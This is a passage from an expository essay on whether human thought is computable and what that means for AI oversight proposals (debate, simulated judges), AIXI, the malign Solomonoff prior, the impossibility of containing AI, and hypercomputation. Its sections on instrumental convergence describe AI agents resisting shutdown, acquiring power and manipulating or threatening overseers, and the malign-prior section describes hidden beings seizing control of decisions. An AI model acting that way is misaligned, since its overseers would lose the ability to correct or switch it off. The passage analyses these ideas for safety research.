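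A more serious weakness is that the steps a person can check may not show whether the AI's answer is true. Verifying a multiplication inside a neural network, for example, shows only that the computer ran the network correctly. The post also acknowledges that a polynomial slowdown could make the human version far too long to write out. It therefore adds a separate oracle for things the AI knows and the human judge doesn't, which is where the obfuscated arguments problem appears.

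### The AI that stands in for the judge

The theorems treat a question to the oracle as a single step for both the debaters and the judge, but in practice the judge asks real people, while the debaters have to predict what people would say. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their 2023 model assumes AI systems can "very accurately simulate human judgements on any query". They suggest that this assumption may be too strong, and leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

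Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues had also proposed having people judge only a sample of the debates. A model would learn from those verdicts to predict the rest. They expected training this model to be easier than training the debaters, since judging a debate should take less skill than winning one.

If human brains are noncomputable, developers might not be able to train a program to simulate human overseers. A program with the right answers always exists for questions of any fixed length, because it could store the answers in a table, but developers have to find a usable program from a limited number of examples. If a noncomputable process often affected people's judgements and left no learnable pattern, those examples would not help predict judgements on new questions.

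The failure might also go unnoticed. After training, the 2023 proposal runs the debate without human feedback and accepts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. If Alice and Bob are both ordinary programs, they could make the same wrong prediction about a judgement that no program can predict, and Bob would have no reason to object. Asking real people about a random sample of the predictions would reveal the problem if such judgements were common, but might miss it if they were rare.

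Human error is a more immediate difficulty, and it doesn't depend on physics. The theorems treat the oracle's answers as correct. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* reports that both the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have identified systematic human error as a weak point for debate. At the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Konstantinos Voudouris of the institute presented evidence that debate can backfire when debaters exploit a judge's consistent biases. The institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* covers only questions about AI research, excluding those that involve value judgements. With these research questions, people have more chance to check a verdict against an experiment.

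### The safety proposals in the four cases

The four cases have different effects on the definition of a goal, the debate theorems and the training of a stand-in. HCH belongs with the stand-ins once programs replace the people in its tree.

| Case | Indirect normativity | Debate theorems | AI that stands in for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncomputable brain | The search may find a program that fits the recordings but reasons differently from the person. | They hold, because the oracle can be any function. | It may fail on judgements that use the noncomputable process. |
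| Quantum speed-up | A suitable program exists, and nobody has to run it. | They hold, but count an expensive prediction as one step. | It may need a quantum computer for some judgements. |
| Uncopyable brain | The recordings cannot identify the person's exact state, so H is at best someone similar. | They hold if each answer is fixed or has a fixed probability. | It can learn typical judgements but may miss some of one person's choices. |
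| Fine detail | The search has no limit on computation, though the recordings may lack the detail. | They hold, with the same hidden cost per prediction. | A learned predictor may succeed where a detailed simulation is too expensive. |

Few of these proposals need a particular individual, so the uncopyable-brain case weakens them less than it might seem to. Indirect normativity would work equally well with a similar person who has the same values, and debate can use a panel of judges. In the quantum-speed-up and fine-detail cases, a stand-in only has to match the judge's verdicts, so it may be able to use a shortcut that a simulation of the brain could not.

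If human brains were noncomputable, this would weaken the safety proposals more than the worry that AI systems could predict their overseers. A system that correctly predicted 90% of its overseers' decisions would still justify concern. But if a debater with the same accuracy made an argument that relied on predicting 1,000 human judgements, it would get about 100 of them wrong. An honest debater could then lose because of its own mistakes, unless its argument could tolerate them. People who hope that human thought is noncomputable because this would make them harder to predict should also expect it to make some kinds of oversight harder.

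Developers can test a model that predicts a person's verdicts on debates without first settling how brains work. Irving and colleagues suggest showing the same debates to the person and the model, then measuring how often they agree. Developers would also need to show some debates to the same people twice, as in the General Social Survey comparison, to avoid mistaking human inconsistency for a failure of the model.

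## Ideal agents, goals and the limits of checking AI

Some well-known arguments about advanced AI start from the theory of computation or from general claims about goals and do not mention brains, so discoveries in neuroscience would not settle them. Several still depend on the physical Church-Turing thesis, and one uses it to show what machines cannot do.

### Solomonoff's prior

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff devised an ideal method for predicting a sequence of symbols without knowing what produces it. The method starts from a prior, which gives every possible sequence a probability before any data arrive. Solomonoff's prior for a string x is the probability that a universal Turing machine prints something beginning with x if coin tosses determine the bits of its program. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes this as

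P(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum is over every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one, so the prior favours sequences with short explanations. To find the probability that the next symbol is 1, the method divides P(x followed by 1) by P(x).

The method learns quickly if some program prints the whole sequence. Suppose the shortest such program has K bits. P then gives every initial stretch of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K). That probability is the product of the probabilities the method gave to each symbol, so it at least halves whenever the method gives the correct symbol a probability of one half or less. This can happen at most K times. If the shortest program has 1,000 bits, the method makes at most 1,000 such predictions, however long the sequence is.

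Hutter gives a similar result for random processes. If μ is the true probability distribution, the expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities add up to at most about 0.35 × K(μ), plus a constant, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that calculates μ. The result assumes a computable world in the sense that some program can calculate the process's probabilities, even if its outcomes are random. If no program can, K(μ) is infinite and the result puts no limit on the total error.

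### AIXI

Solomonoff's method only predicts. Hutter combined it with planning to define AIXI, an ideal agent that acts in an unknown environment to collect reward. In each cycle k, AIXI takes an action aₖ and receives a perception xₖ, which includes a reward rₖ. It chooses

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(xₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The symbol in round brackets after each "max" or "Σ" is what varies, and m is the last cycle AIXI plans for. The final sum covers every program q that would produce the perceptions x₁ to xₘ in response to the actions a₁ to aₘ. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. It picks the action that leads to the most reward on average, assuming it also chooses well later.

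In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use AIXI as a theoretical upper limit on machine intelligence. They note that AIXI's guarantees cover every physically possible environment only if a Turing machine can simulate all physical processes that use finite resources. This condition is the bold form of the thesis, applied to the agent's whole environment rather than only to brains. The theory does not require an ergodic environment, so it covers the kind of world that Landgrebe and Smith thought machines could not handle.

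AIXI's guarantees are fairly weak even in a computable world. It gets the highest average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the prior, but another agent may do better in a particular one. If AIXI has to choose between two doors that lock behind it, for example, it cannot use what it learns later to correct a mistake. The average also depends on which universal machine defines the lengths of programs. Bennett (2023) explains in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* that changing the machine adds only a constant number of errors to passive prediction but can undermine claims that an acting agent is optimal. An agent that wrongly expects an action to be disastrous may never try it and find out.

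AIXI is also uncomputable. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as limit-computable, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settle on AIXI's action, but the program can't confirm that they have settled. If the modest form of the thesis is true, nobody can build AIXI. A world that contains a second AIXI falls outside the first one's hypotheses, a problem that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) addresses by allowing a wider class of environments. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, competes with every agent whose program has up to l bits and takes up to t steps per cycle, but AIXItl itself needs about t × 2^l steps per cycle, or about 10^30 × t for 100-bit programs.

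### An oracle in the environment

Suppose AIXI's world contains a box that answers every halting question. No program can reproduce its answers, so the true environment is not among AIXI's hypotheses. The same could be true of a world with people in it if noncomputable thinking affected their actions.

AIXI may still predict well enough. If a program K bits long assigns probabilities to sequences, P gives every sequence at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the program gives it. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) calls this property dominance. It holds whatever produced the sequence, so Solomonoff's method predicts almost as well as the best short program, even if no program is exactly right.

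Suppose a 10,000-bit program predicts a million of someone's choices and typically gives the actual choice a probability of 93.3%. Its log loss is 0.1 bits per choice, since −log₂(0.933) is about 0.1, or 100,000 bits in total. The total for Solomonoff's method can be at most 10,000 bits higher, so its typical probability would be at least 92.7%. A noncomputable process in the person's brain would limit how good the best program could be, but it would not widen the gap between that program and Solomonoff's method.

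Solomonoff's method can even learn to predict the halting box. Suppose the box answers the halting question for every program of up to 40 bits, in order. Chaitin's short program gives the same answers when it includes the right 41 bits, so Solomonoff's method makes at most one bad prediction for each bit of that program, counting those 41. The method can do this only because it is uncomputable. An approximation that people could build would still have to wait for slow programs to halt, though it could query the box.

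Good predictions do not guarantee good actions, but Hutter sees no need to build noncomputable devices into AI, because the world that matters to people "seems mainly to be computable". He gives more weight to the possibility that evolution stored information in human genes that no efficient program could rediscover, such as the first bits of the halting probability. Even then, developers could copy that information from the genes.

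### The malign prior

Christiano argued in 2016 that Solomonoff's prior is "malign", meaning that anyone who relied on its predictions might hand control to beings inside the programs it considers. The argument has six premises:

1. Someone uses the prior to make important decisions.
2. Some short programs simulate whole universes in which intelligent beings evolve.
3. Some of these beings want to influence other universes and realise that someone there may be using the prior.
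4. They can control their program's output, for instance by writing symbols in a place that a short rule picks out. At first they make the output match what the user has observed.
5. Programs like theirs have at least as much weight in the prior as the program that straightforwardly describes the user's world.
6. When a decision matters to them, they change the output to influence it.

Premise 5 is the hardest to assess because nobody knows how to calculate the lengths of the programs involved. The straightforward program has to specify the laws of the user's world and then pick out one stream of data from everything in it. The beings can concentrate on streams that someone is likely to use for important decisions, so their program might need fewer bits to find the right one. If one program is ten bits shorter than the other, the prior gives it about 1,000 times as much weight.

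Premise 2 requires the beings to live in a world that a Turing machine can simulate, because every hypothesis in the prior is a program. Our own world need not be computable. Even if human thought relied on a noncomputable process, a different kind of intelligence might evolve in a computable universe. The premise fails only if no computable process can produce beings intelligent enough to carry out the plan. If our world were noncomputable, the prior would also contain no exactly correct program to compete with theirs, although the beings would have trouble predicting our world too.

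The amount of computation a simulation needs makes no difference, because the prior does not depend on how long programs run. A modified prior could add log₂ of a program's running time to its length. A program that ran for 10^60 times as many steps as another would then have a penalty about 200 bits larger. This would count heavily against simulated universes, but a straightforward simulation of the user's world might be just as slow.

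Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict internet text can be seen as approximating the ideal method with limited resources. However, a language model performs a limited number of operations for each word and could not simulate a universe, so Christiano's argument does not apply to it directly.

### A program that checks for harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use the halting problem to argue that no program can reliably contain every possible AI. Their proof has five steps:

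1. Suppose a program called Harm can always determine, in finite time, whether running a program R on an input D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a program called HaltHarm that first runs T on I, isolated from the outside world. If T stops, HaltHarm then runs a routine that harms people.
3. T cannot hurt anyone while it is isolated, so HaltHarm causes harm exactly when T halts on I.
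4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm with the input (T, I). The answer reveals whether T halts.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so Harm does not exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a program if it would cause harm and letting it run otherwise. This requires solving Harm, the problem of deciding whether a program would cause harm. They also assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input, which would make checking it as hard as checking programs in general.

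Like the halting proof, this one leaves particular cases open. It doesn't show that any given AI is dangerous, or that nobody could establish that it is safe. A checker can avoid approving anything harmful by rejecting every program it cannot prove safe. It will then reject some harmless programs, so it doesn't meet the definition of containment, but it may be acceptable in practice.

### The thesis in reverse

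The argument from brains to computers uses the physical Church-Turing thesis to show that computers can do a great deal, while the containment argument needs it to show that checkers cannot do more than Turing machines. Alfonseca and colleagues appeal to the Church-Turing thesis, which they state as the assumption that Turing machines can compute all computable functions. The original thesis is enough if the checker is a program or a person following rules, but ruling out every checking device that anyone could build requires the modest form of the physical thesis. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) makes the physical thesis an explicit premise for applying computability theory to AI.

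If the modest form is false, a checker might be able to use a halting oracle. To check an ordinary AI program, the checker would write a second program that simulates the AI and its surroundings and stops as soon as anyone in the simulation is harmed, then use the oracle to find out whether the second program ever stops. This would work if the AI and its surroundings were computable and the checker knew enough about them. If the AI could use the same oracle, the checker would again have no method that works for every AI.

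Noncomputable brains could therefore weaken this argument for pessimism, but only if they let people reliably answer halting questions, which no checking program can do.

### Finite machines and checkable designs

Because real computers have finite memory, the obstacle to checking any one of them is the memory and time required, not undecidability. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a checker would need to be much larger than the computer it checks, and checking the checker would require a larger one still. A machine with only a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with about 301,000 digits. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), suggests a limit of around 2^80 states. At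 10^18 states a second, checking that many would take about two weeks.

Setting a deadline also removes the undecidability. "Will this program cause harm within ten years?" is decidable if a Turing machine can simulate the program and its surroundings for that long. This optimistic reply assumes the bold form of the thesis, at least for the relevant part of the world. It also assumes that someone can measure the starting conditions and has enough computing power to run the simulation.

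Melo and colleagues mainly propose designing AI so that people can check it. Developers would start with components proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. For example, an ordinary neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers always halts. If its input has L bits, a checker could in principle test all 2^L inputs. It takes less computation to add a filter that checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default.

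Putting such a model in a loop, as people do when they build AI agents, can remove the guarantee that it halts. Melo and colleagues propose restoring the guarantee by forcing the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They acknowledge that halting does not make a system safe and that the filter needs a definition of acceptable output. Defining acceptable output is harder than forcing the system to halt. A filter can easily check that a number lies between 0 and 1, but judging whether an email will eventually hurt someone requires a forecast about the world.

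Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that restricting AI to finite, halting designs makes checking decidable only for one fixed system at a time, and that even this check can be intractable. No algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next change. But developers don't need one that works for every system, because they could allow a system to change itself only when it supplies a proof that the change is safe. Gumbau Mezquita thinks such restrictions sacrifice generality, but the theorems do not show how much useful ability a system would lose.

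Fox criticises a second argument by Alfonseca and colleagues, which uses Rice's theorem. According to this theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions or none of them have it. Fox points out that containment may also depend on how a program works. Two programs might give the same outputs while only one briefly writes a secret into memory that an outsider can read. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of that kind. The objection does not affect the HaltHarm proof, which does not use the theorem.

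### Orthogonality

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could be brilliant at planning. AIXI illustrates the idea because the rewards in its formula can come from any computable rule. Replacing the rule changes AIXI's goal but not how it learns and plans.

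The orthogonality thesis requires that the ability to find effective actions does not by itself determine which outcomes an agent prefers. It does not require brains to be computable. Some philosophers reject the thesis, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent agent would recognise moral truths and be motivated by them. Bostrom replies that "intelligence" here means skill at prediction and planning, which an agent could have without being moved by moral truths. The thesis also concerns only which combinations of goals and abilities are possible, and training might tend to produce some of them and not others.

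There could be an exception if human values depended on a noncomputable process in the brain. A digital machine might then be unable to calculate exactly how much people would value each outcome. This would strengthen the worry about AI goals, because the machine could still pursue a goal such as making paperclips but could not follow human values exactly.

### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that most final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Hutter described examples in 2003. A robot rewarded for its work will also try to maintain itself, because a malfunction would reduce its reward. A sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it.

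Alex Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version in 2021. Their theorem concerns an agent that can fully observe a world with finitely many states. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent maximises its total reward, usually weighting later rewards less. They measure the agent's power in a state as roughly the best total reward it could obtain from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

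Suppose a robot can accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and then choose among three other final states. Its reward depends only on the final state. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so staying on is optimal in the other 18, or 75%. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, staying on would be optimal in 99% of assignments. The theorem extends this counting argument to cases where one action preserves a copy of every option that another action offers, plus others.

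The result holds however the agent finds its best action, whether it is a digital computer, a living brain or a machine with a halting oracle. It depends on the structure of the options and on counting all the rearranged reward functions equally. But developers do not choose goals at random, and they could give shutdown the highest reward. Real AI systems are also not optimal. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022, though, that similar results hold for many other decision procedures, provided that changing the goal can redirect the agent to any of the options.

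The conclusion that an agent seeking power will harm people requires premises beyond the theorem: that training gives the system goals for which power is useful, that pursuing those goals conflicts with human interests, and that the system can overcome human resistance. Noncomputable human abilities could weaken the last premise if they gave people a lasting advantage. But an AI system could gain resources or prevent people from switching it off without matching every human ability.

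## What physics says about noncomputable processes

Nobody has observed a physical process that computes more than a Turing machine can. Several theorems show that no such process could exist if space, time and information have certain properties, and there is good but incomplete evidence that they do. The proposed exceptions all assume something infinite, such as a computer that runs forever or a quantity with unlimited precision.

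### Gandy's theorem

Turing's argument for the thesis of 1936 relied on the limits of a human clerk. In 1980 Robin Gandy looked for limits that apply to machines instead. According to Copeland and colleagues, he made only two assumptions about physics: a machine's smallest parts have some minimum size, and no effect travels faster than light. Nayebi (2012), in *Practical Intractability*, summarises the four principles that Gandy based on them:

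- The machine has a set of possible states and a fixed rule that turns each state into the next.
- There is a limit on how many levels of parts within parts it has.
- Each state fits together from parts of limited size in exactly one way.
- Each part of the next state depends only on a limited part of the present one.

Gandy proved that a Turing machine can compute anything that a machine obeying these principles can. Unlike Turing's clerk, Gandy's machine may change any number of its parts at once.

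A simpler version of the proof comes from Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*. They assume that the laws of physics are the same at all places and times, that a region of finite size has finitely many possible states, and that influences travel at a limited speed. They also assume that all but a finite part of space starts out inactive, and that inactive space stays inactive until something reaches it. The proof has four steps:

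1. Divide space into equal cubes, each with the same finite list of possible states.
2. Choose a time step so short that no influence travels further than the width of one cube. A cube's next state then depends only on itself and the 26 cubes around it.
3. Since the laws never vary, one finite table gives the next state of every cube. If each cube had two possible states, the table would have 2^27 rows, or about 134 million.
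4. Only finitely many cubes are active at any time, so a Turing machine can update them one by one and repeat this for any number of steps.

This establishes the bold form for any world that meets the assumptions, but not the total form. John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step, depending on how many of their neighbours are on. It meets all the assumptions, yet no program can determine for every starting pattern whether the pattern will ever settle down.

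Most of the assumptions are empirical. Relativity strongly supports the speed limit, and experiments support the claim that the laws are the same everywhere. The claim that a region has finitely many states is less secure. Arrighi and Dowek show that the theorem fails if any one of the assumptions is dropped. For example, if the laws changed over time so that a switch flipped in the nth hour exactly when the nth program halts, watching the switch would solve the halting problem. But if an assumption is false, physics could still be computable, though the theorem would no longer prove it.

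*Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) says it is hard to imagine a device people could build that violates Gandy's principles. Copeland and colleagues do not think Gandy's argument succeeds and regard his conclusion as an open empirical hypothesis. Gandy himself excluded analog machines, which use continuously varying quantities, and machines that obey Newton's laws, which allow signals to travel at any speed. Excluding analog machines matters more than excluding Newtonian ones, because quantum states vary continuously, whereas Newton's laws are only approximately true.

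### The quantum version

Quantum theory alone does not forbid noncomputable processes. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out in 1997 that its basic rules allow a process that takes a number i and a qubit, and flips the qubit if and only if the ith program halts. Deutsch's proof that quantum computers compute only Turing-computable functions does not rule this out, because it covers only machines that perform simple operations on a few qubits at a time.

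Arrighi and Dowek therefore add physical assumptions to quantum theory. A qubit has infinitely many possible states, so they assume instead that a measurement of any finite region has finitely many possible outcomes. They keep the speed limit and require the whole system to evolve reversibly, as quantum theory says an isolated system does. Because entanglement links the states of separate objects, knowing the state of every cube is not enough to know the state of the whole system. But an earlier theorem by Arrighi and two colleagues shows that any process meeting these conditions breaks down into identical operations on small neighbourhoods. A Turing machine can calculate the effect of each operation, so it can calculate how the whole system evolves.

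The finite number of outcomes and the speed limit are again empirical assumptions. The proof also requires all amplitudes to come from a restricted set of computable numbers, which is harder to test. Repeating a measurement N times could estimate a noncomputable amplitude with an error of about 1/√N. Each further decimal digit would therefore take a hundred times as many measurements, and 20 digits would take about 10^40. At any achievable accuracy, some computable number would fit the results just as well.

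Another gap is that the theorem describes space as cells and time as steps, while the Standard Model, physicists' best theory of particles, describes continuous fields. Putting those fields on a grid introduces a symmetry between left and right that the Standard Model doesn't have. Aaronson's *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?* treats this as a technical problem with technical solutions, such as simulating a theory with an extra dimension whose boundary behaves in the desired way. The failure of the first simulation method doesn't show that physics is noncomputable.

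### How much information fits in a region

The best argument for a finite number of states comes from black holes. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed that a system with total energy E inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where c is the speed of light and ħ is the constant that appears in quantum mechanics. If an object could hold more, dropping it into a black hole could reduce the total entropy of the universe, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. For a 1.4-kilogram ball with a radius of 7 centimetres, about the size of a human brain, the limit is roughly 2.5 × 10^42 bits.

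The empirical premise is that the second law still holds when black holes are involved. Physicists have strong theoretical reasons to believe this, but they have not tested the bound directly, because ordinary objects fall far below it. The bound also limits only how many distinguishable states a region has, which does not imply that the law connecting those states is computable.

In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, Aaronson counts the Bekenstein bound among several results about quantum gravity that favour a computable universe. He presents this as his personal belief, and says that whether the physical thesis is true is close to the limit of what science could hope to settle.

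### The proposed exceptions

Each proposal in the table would contradict some form of the thesis if its idealisation were physically possible.

| Proposal | Forms it would break | Idealisation |
|---|---|---|
| Wave equation | Bold and total | A starting wave with infinitely fine ripples |
| Relativistic machine | Modest, bold and total | A computer that can run forever with unlimited memory |
| Analog device | Modest, bold and total, if people can use it | A quantity that people can read to unlimited precision |
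| Kieu's quantum device | Modest, bold and total | Unlimited energy, and a way to know that the device ran slowly enough |
| Spectral gap | Total only | A material of infinite or ever-growing size |

#### A wave with a noncomputable height

In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave can start with a computable shape and later have a noncomputable one, even though it obeys the ordinary wave equation in three dimensions. A simplified example shows how. Suppose the wave starts at rest, its height at distance r from a central point is f(r), and it travels one unit of distance per unit of time. Its height at the centre at time 1 is then

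f(1) + f′(1),

where f′ is the slope of f. To construct f, run all programs in parallel. When the nth one halts, add a ripple

2^(−a−n) sin(2^n(r − 1)),

where a is that program's number on the list of all programs. The ripple's height is never more than 2^(−a−n), but its slope at r = 1 is 2^(−a).

A program can calculate f to any accuracy, because the later ripples are too low to matter. It cannot calculate the slope in the same way, because a program early in the list may run for an extremely long time before it halts and then add a tiny ripple with a large slope. At r = 1 the ripples all have height zero, so the height at the centre at time 1 is the sum of 2^(−a) over every program a that halts. The ath binary digit of that sum is 1 exactly when program a halts.

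Copeland and Shagrir say nobody knows whether starting conditions like those of Pour-El and Richards are physically possible. In this example, each ripple is half as long as the one before. If the first is a metre long, the 35th is shorter than the width of an atom, so no material made of atoms could carry the rest.

#### A computer outside a black hole

Some proposals fit infinitely many steps into a finite time. A "Zeno machine" takes half an hour for its first step, a quarter of an hour for its second and so on, so it finishes after an hour. It could run any program and record whether the program ever stopped. But its 156th step would have to take less than the Planck time, about 5 × 10^−44 seconds, and current physics may not apply to such short intervals. Potgieter (2008) notes in *Zeno machines and hypercomputation* that the result is also sometimes undefined. If the machine keeps switching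 a digit between 0 and 1, nothing determines what the digit is when the hour ends.

A relativistic machine avoids both problems because its computer works at an ordinary speed. Copeland and Shagrir describe a version by István Németi and colleagues in Budapest, which uses a slowly rotating black hole:

1. A traveller writes down 0, meaning "never halts", and sends the program in question to a computer on Earth.
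2. The computer runs the program and sends a signal to the traveller only if it halts.
3. The traveller falls towards the black hole. Earth's clocks run faster and faster compared with the traveller's, without any upper limit.
4. By a certain moment on the traveller's clock, the whole of the computer's endless future has passed. Any signal it ever sent has arrived.
5. If there was a signal, the traveller changes the 0 to 1. Either way, the answer is now correct.
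6. The hole's rotation counteracts the forces that would otherwise tear the traveller apart, so the traveller survives and can use the answer.

Németi and colleagues say that this does not conflict with accepted scientific principles and that people might build such a machine one day. Copeland and Shagrir call that suggestion highly controversial. The computer on Earth must never break down or run out of memory or energy. If it stops after N steps, a traveller who receives no signal learns only that the program did not halt within N steps, which anyone could find out by running it. The black hole must also last long enough, but in theory black holes slowly evaporate. Light that follows the traveller in gains energy without limit, which might destroy the traveller or change the inside of the black hole. Even if everything worked, the traveller could never bring the answer back to Earth, because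 Earth's entire future would already have passed.

#### Unlimited precision

An analog device could compute more than a Turing machine if it contained a quantity whose digits encoded the answers to halting questions. One theoretical design is a neural network with such a number as one of its weights. Hernández-Espinosa, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2017), in *Is there any real substance to the claims for a 'new computationalism'?*, know of no actual devices or physical processes that correspond to such models.

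Suppose the binary digits of a rod's length in metres listed the answers to the halting problem. The atoms at its ends are about 10^−10 metres wide, so its length is not well defined beyond about the 33rd digit. Even without atoms, the 116th digit would represent a distance below the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^−35 metres, where most physicists expect the ordinary concept of distance to break down. A stored table could easily hold that many answers. If the Bekenstein bound is right, no finite object can store infinitely many digits by any method. There is also no reason to expect a quantity found in nature to encode the halting problem.

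#### Kieu's adiabatic computer

The physicist Tien Kieu proposed a quantum device to determine whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients, such as x² − 61y² = 1, has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can do this for every such equation.

Kieu represents each unknown by the number of energy units in a quantum oscillator. The system's total energy is the square of the difference between the two sides of the equation, so its lowest possible energy is zero exactly when a solution exists. An operator starts with a simpler system in its lowest-energy state and gradually changes it into the one that represents the equation. According to the adiabatic theorem of quantum mechanics, the system stays in its lowest-energy state if the change is slow enough. The operator then measures the number of energy units in each oscillator and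 checks whether these numbers solve the equation.

If the numbers fail to solve the equation, the operator cannot tell whether no solution exists or the process ran too fast. A computable formula for a safe speed would not help, because a Turing machine could then simulate the device for the required time and solve the problem itself. Kieu instead proposed repeating the process at slower and slower speeds until one state appeared more than half the time, and taking that to be the lowest-energy state. In 2006 the mathematician Warren Smith described small quantum systems in which a different state passes this test, so the method can give a wrong answer.

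The device also needs unlimited energy. Even a short equation can have a large smallest solution. For x² − 61y² = 1, the smallest solution in positive whole numbers is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. In general, the smallest solution can grow faster than any computable function of the equation's length, and the device must be able to hold that many units of energy.

#### The spectral gap

The spectral gap of a material is the difference between its lowest energy and the next one up. If the possible energies continue smoothly from the lowest, the material is "gapless". Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved in 2015 that no program can always determine whether a material is gapped or gapless from a description of how its neighbouring particles interact. They constructed a family of infinite two-dimensional lattices of atoms in which the gap depends on whether a particular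 program halts.

The possible energies of any finite lattice come from a finite table of numbers, so a program can calculate them to any accuracy, although the table grows exponentially with the number of particles. But no program can calculate in general how large a lattice must be before its behaviour switches from gapless to gapped. A physicist might therefore measure larger and larger samples without being able to tell whether the next one would behave differently.

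Copeland and Shagrir regard this as a problem only for the total form, because a Turing machine may still be able to simulate every process involved. Cubitt and his co-authors acknowledge that their model is highly artificial. Its atoms may also need far more possible states than atoms in real materials have.

### Gödel's theorem and simulating the universe

The distinction between the bold and total forms matters for a recent argument that nobody could simulate the universe. It relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If a program can list a theory's axioms, and the theory is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in it. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue as follows:

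1. A complete theory of physics would consist of finitely many axioms and mechanical rules for deriving everything else, including space and time.
2. It would have to include arithmetic, so some truths would have no proof in it.
3. Some of these truths would be physical facts, such as the detailed state of a black hole.
4. Something that follows no algorithm must therefore settle those facts.
5. A simulation follows an algorithm, so it would leave them out. The universe is therefore not a simulation.

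The argument fails at the fourth step, because a process can produce a fact without proving anything about it. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, makes this objection using the Game of Life. Some questions about its patterns are undecidable, but a computer can always compute the next step. A commenter in the forum discussion *Universe can't be a simulation?* (2025) used the same example. To support their conclusion, Faizal and colleagues would need a physical system whose next state depended on the answer to an undecidable question. They cite the undecidability of the spectral gap and similar results, but these results count against the total form, and a simulation requires only the bold form.

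Redden also says that nobody has shown a hypercomputer to be physically realisable "due to the Church-Turing thesis". The objection does not need this reason, which is circular because the two sides disagree about whether the physical version of the thesis is true.

Faizal, Shabir and Khan (2025) reach the same conclusion in a companion paper, *Application of Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem to Quantum Gravity*. They rely on Chaitin's theorem that any such theory has a number c for which it can never prove that a string needs a program longer than c bits to print it. But a computer can print strings that need longer programs without proving that they do. If it prints the results of a million coin tosses, the shortest program for that string will almost certainly be close to a million bits long.

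Noncomputable physics would not rule out that our universe is a simulation. As Aaronson points out, a larger universe that also had noncomputable physics might be able to simulate ours. In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2025) assumes instead that the physical Church-Turing thesis is true, and proves that we could then be in a simulation, even one that we are running ourselves.

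### Using and testing a hypercomputer

In a blog post, *Deflating Hypercomputation*, Piccinini requires that a finite observer be able to use a computation, and he concludes that none of the recent proposals for hypercomputation meets this condition. To solve the halting problem with a wave, for instance, someone would have to prepare infinitely many ripples and then read infinitely many digits of the wave's height.

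This supports the modest form but not the bold form. The condition suits many practical questions, although it may seem to make the modest form true by definition. For example, a company that wanted to check programs for safety would need a device that accepted any program and gave a readable answer.

Suppose someone built a small box that seemed to answer every halting question. If it said that a program halts, a tester could confirm this by running the program until it stopped, but if the box was wrong, the tester might wait forever without finding out. If it said that a program never halts, the tester could discover a mistake by running the program and seeing it stop. The tester could sometimes prove that the program never halts, but no program can find such a proof in every case.

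Even if the box answered every test question correctly, that would not prove it was a hypercomputer, because an ordinary computer with a stored table can match any finite set of answers. Testers could make this explanation less plausible by choosing new questions at random, but they could not rule it out.

Hypercomputation may still be testable with finite evidence, since scientists accept many general laws on that basis. The best evidence would come from a well-tested physical theory that explained how a supposed hypercomputer worked and implied that its answers were right. Without such a theory, a clever program would usually be a more likely explanation for the answers.

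### How strong the evidence is

Copeland and Shagrir conclude that there is "not a shred of evidence" that the total form is false in the actual universe, but that it would be premature to assert that it is true. Caution is especially appropriate here because a single machine with unlimited memory would refute the total form. Whether the universe could supply that much memory is a question for cosmology.

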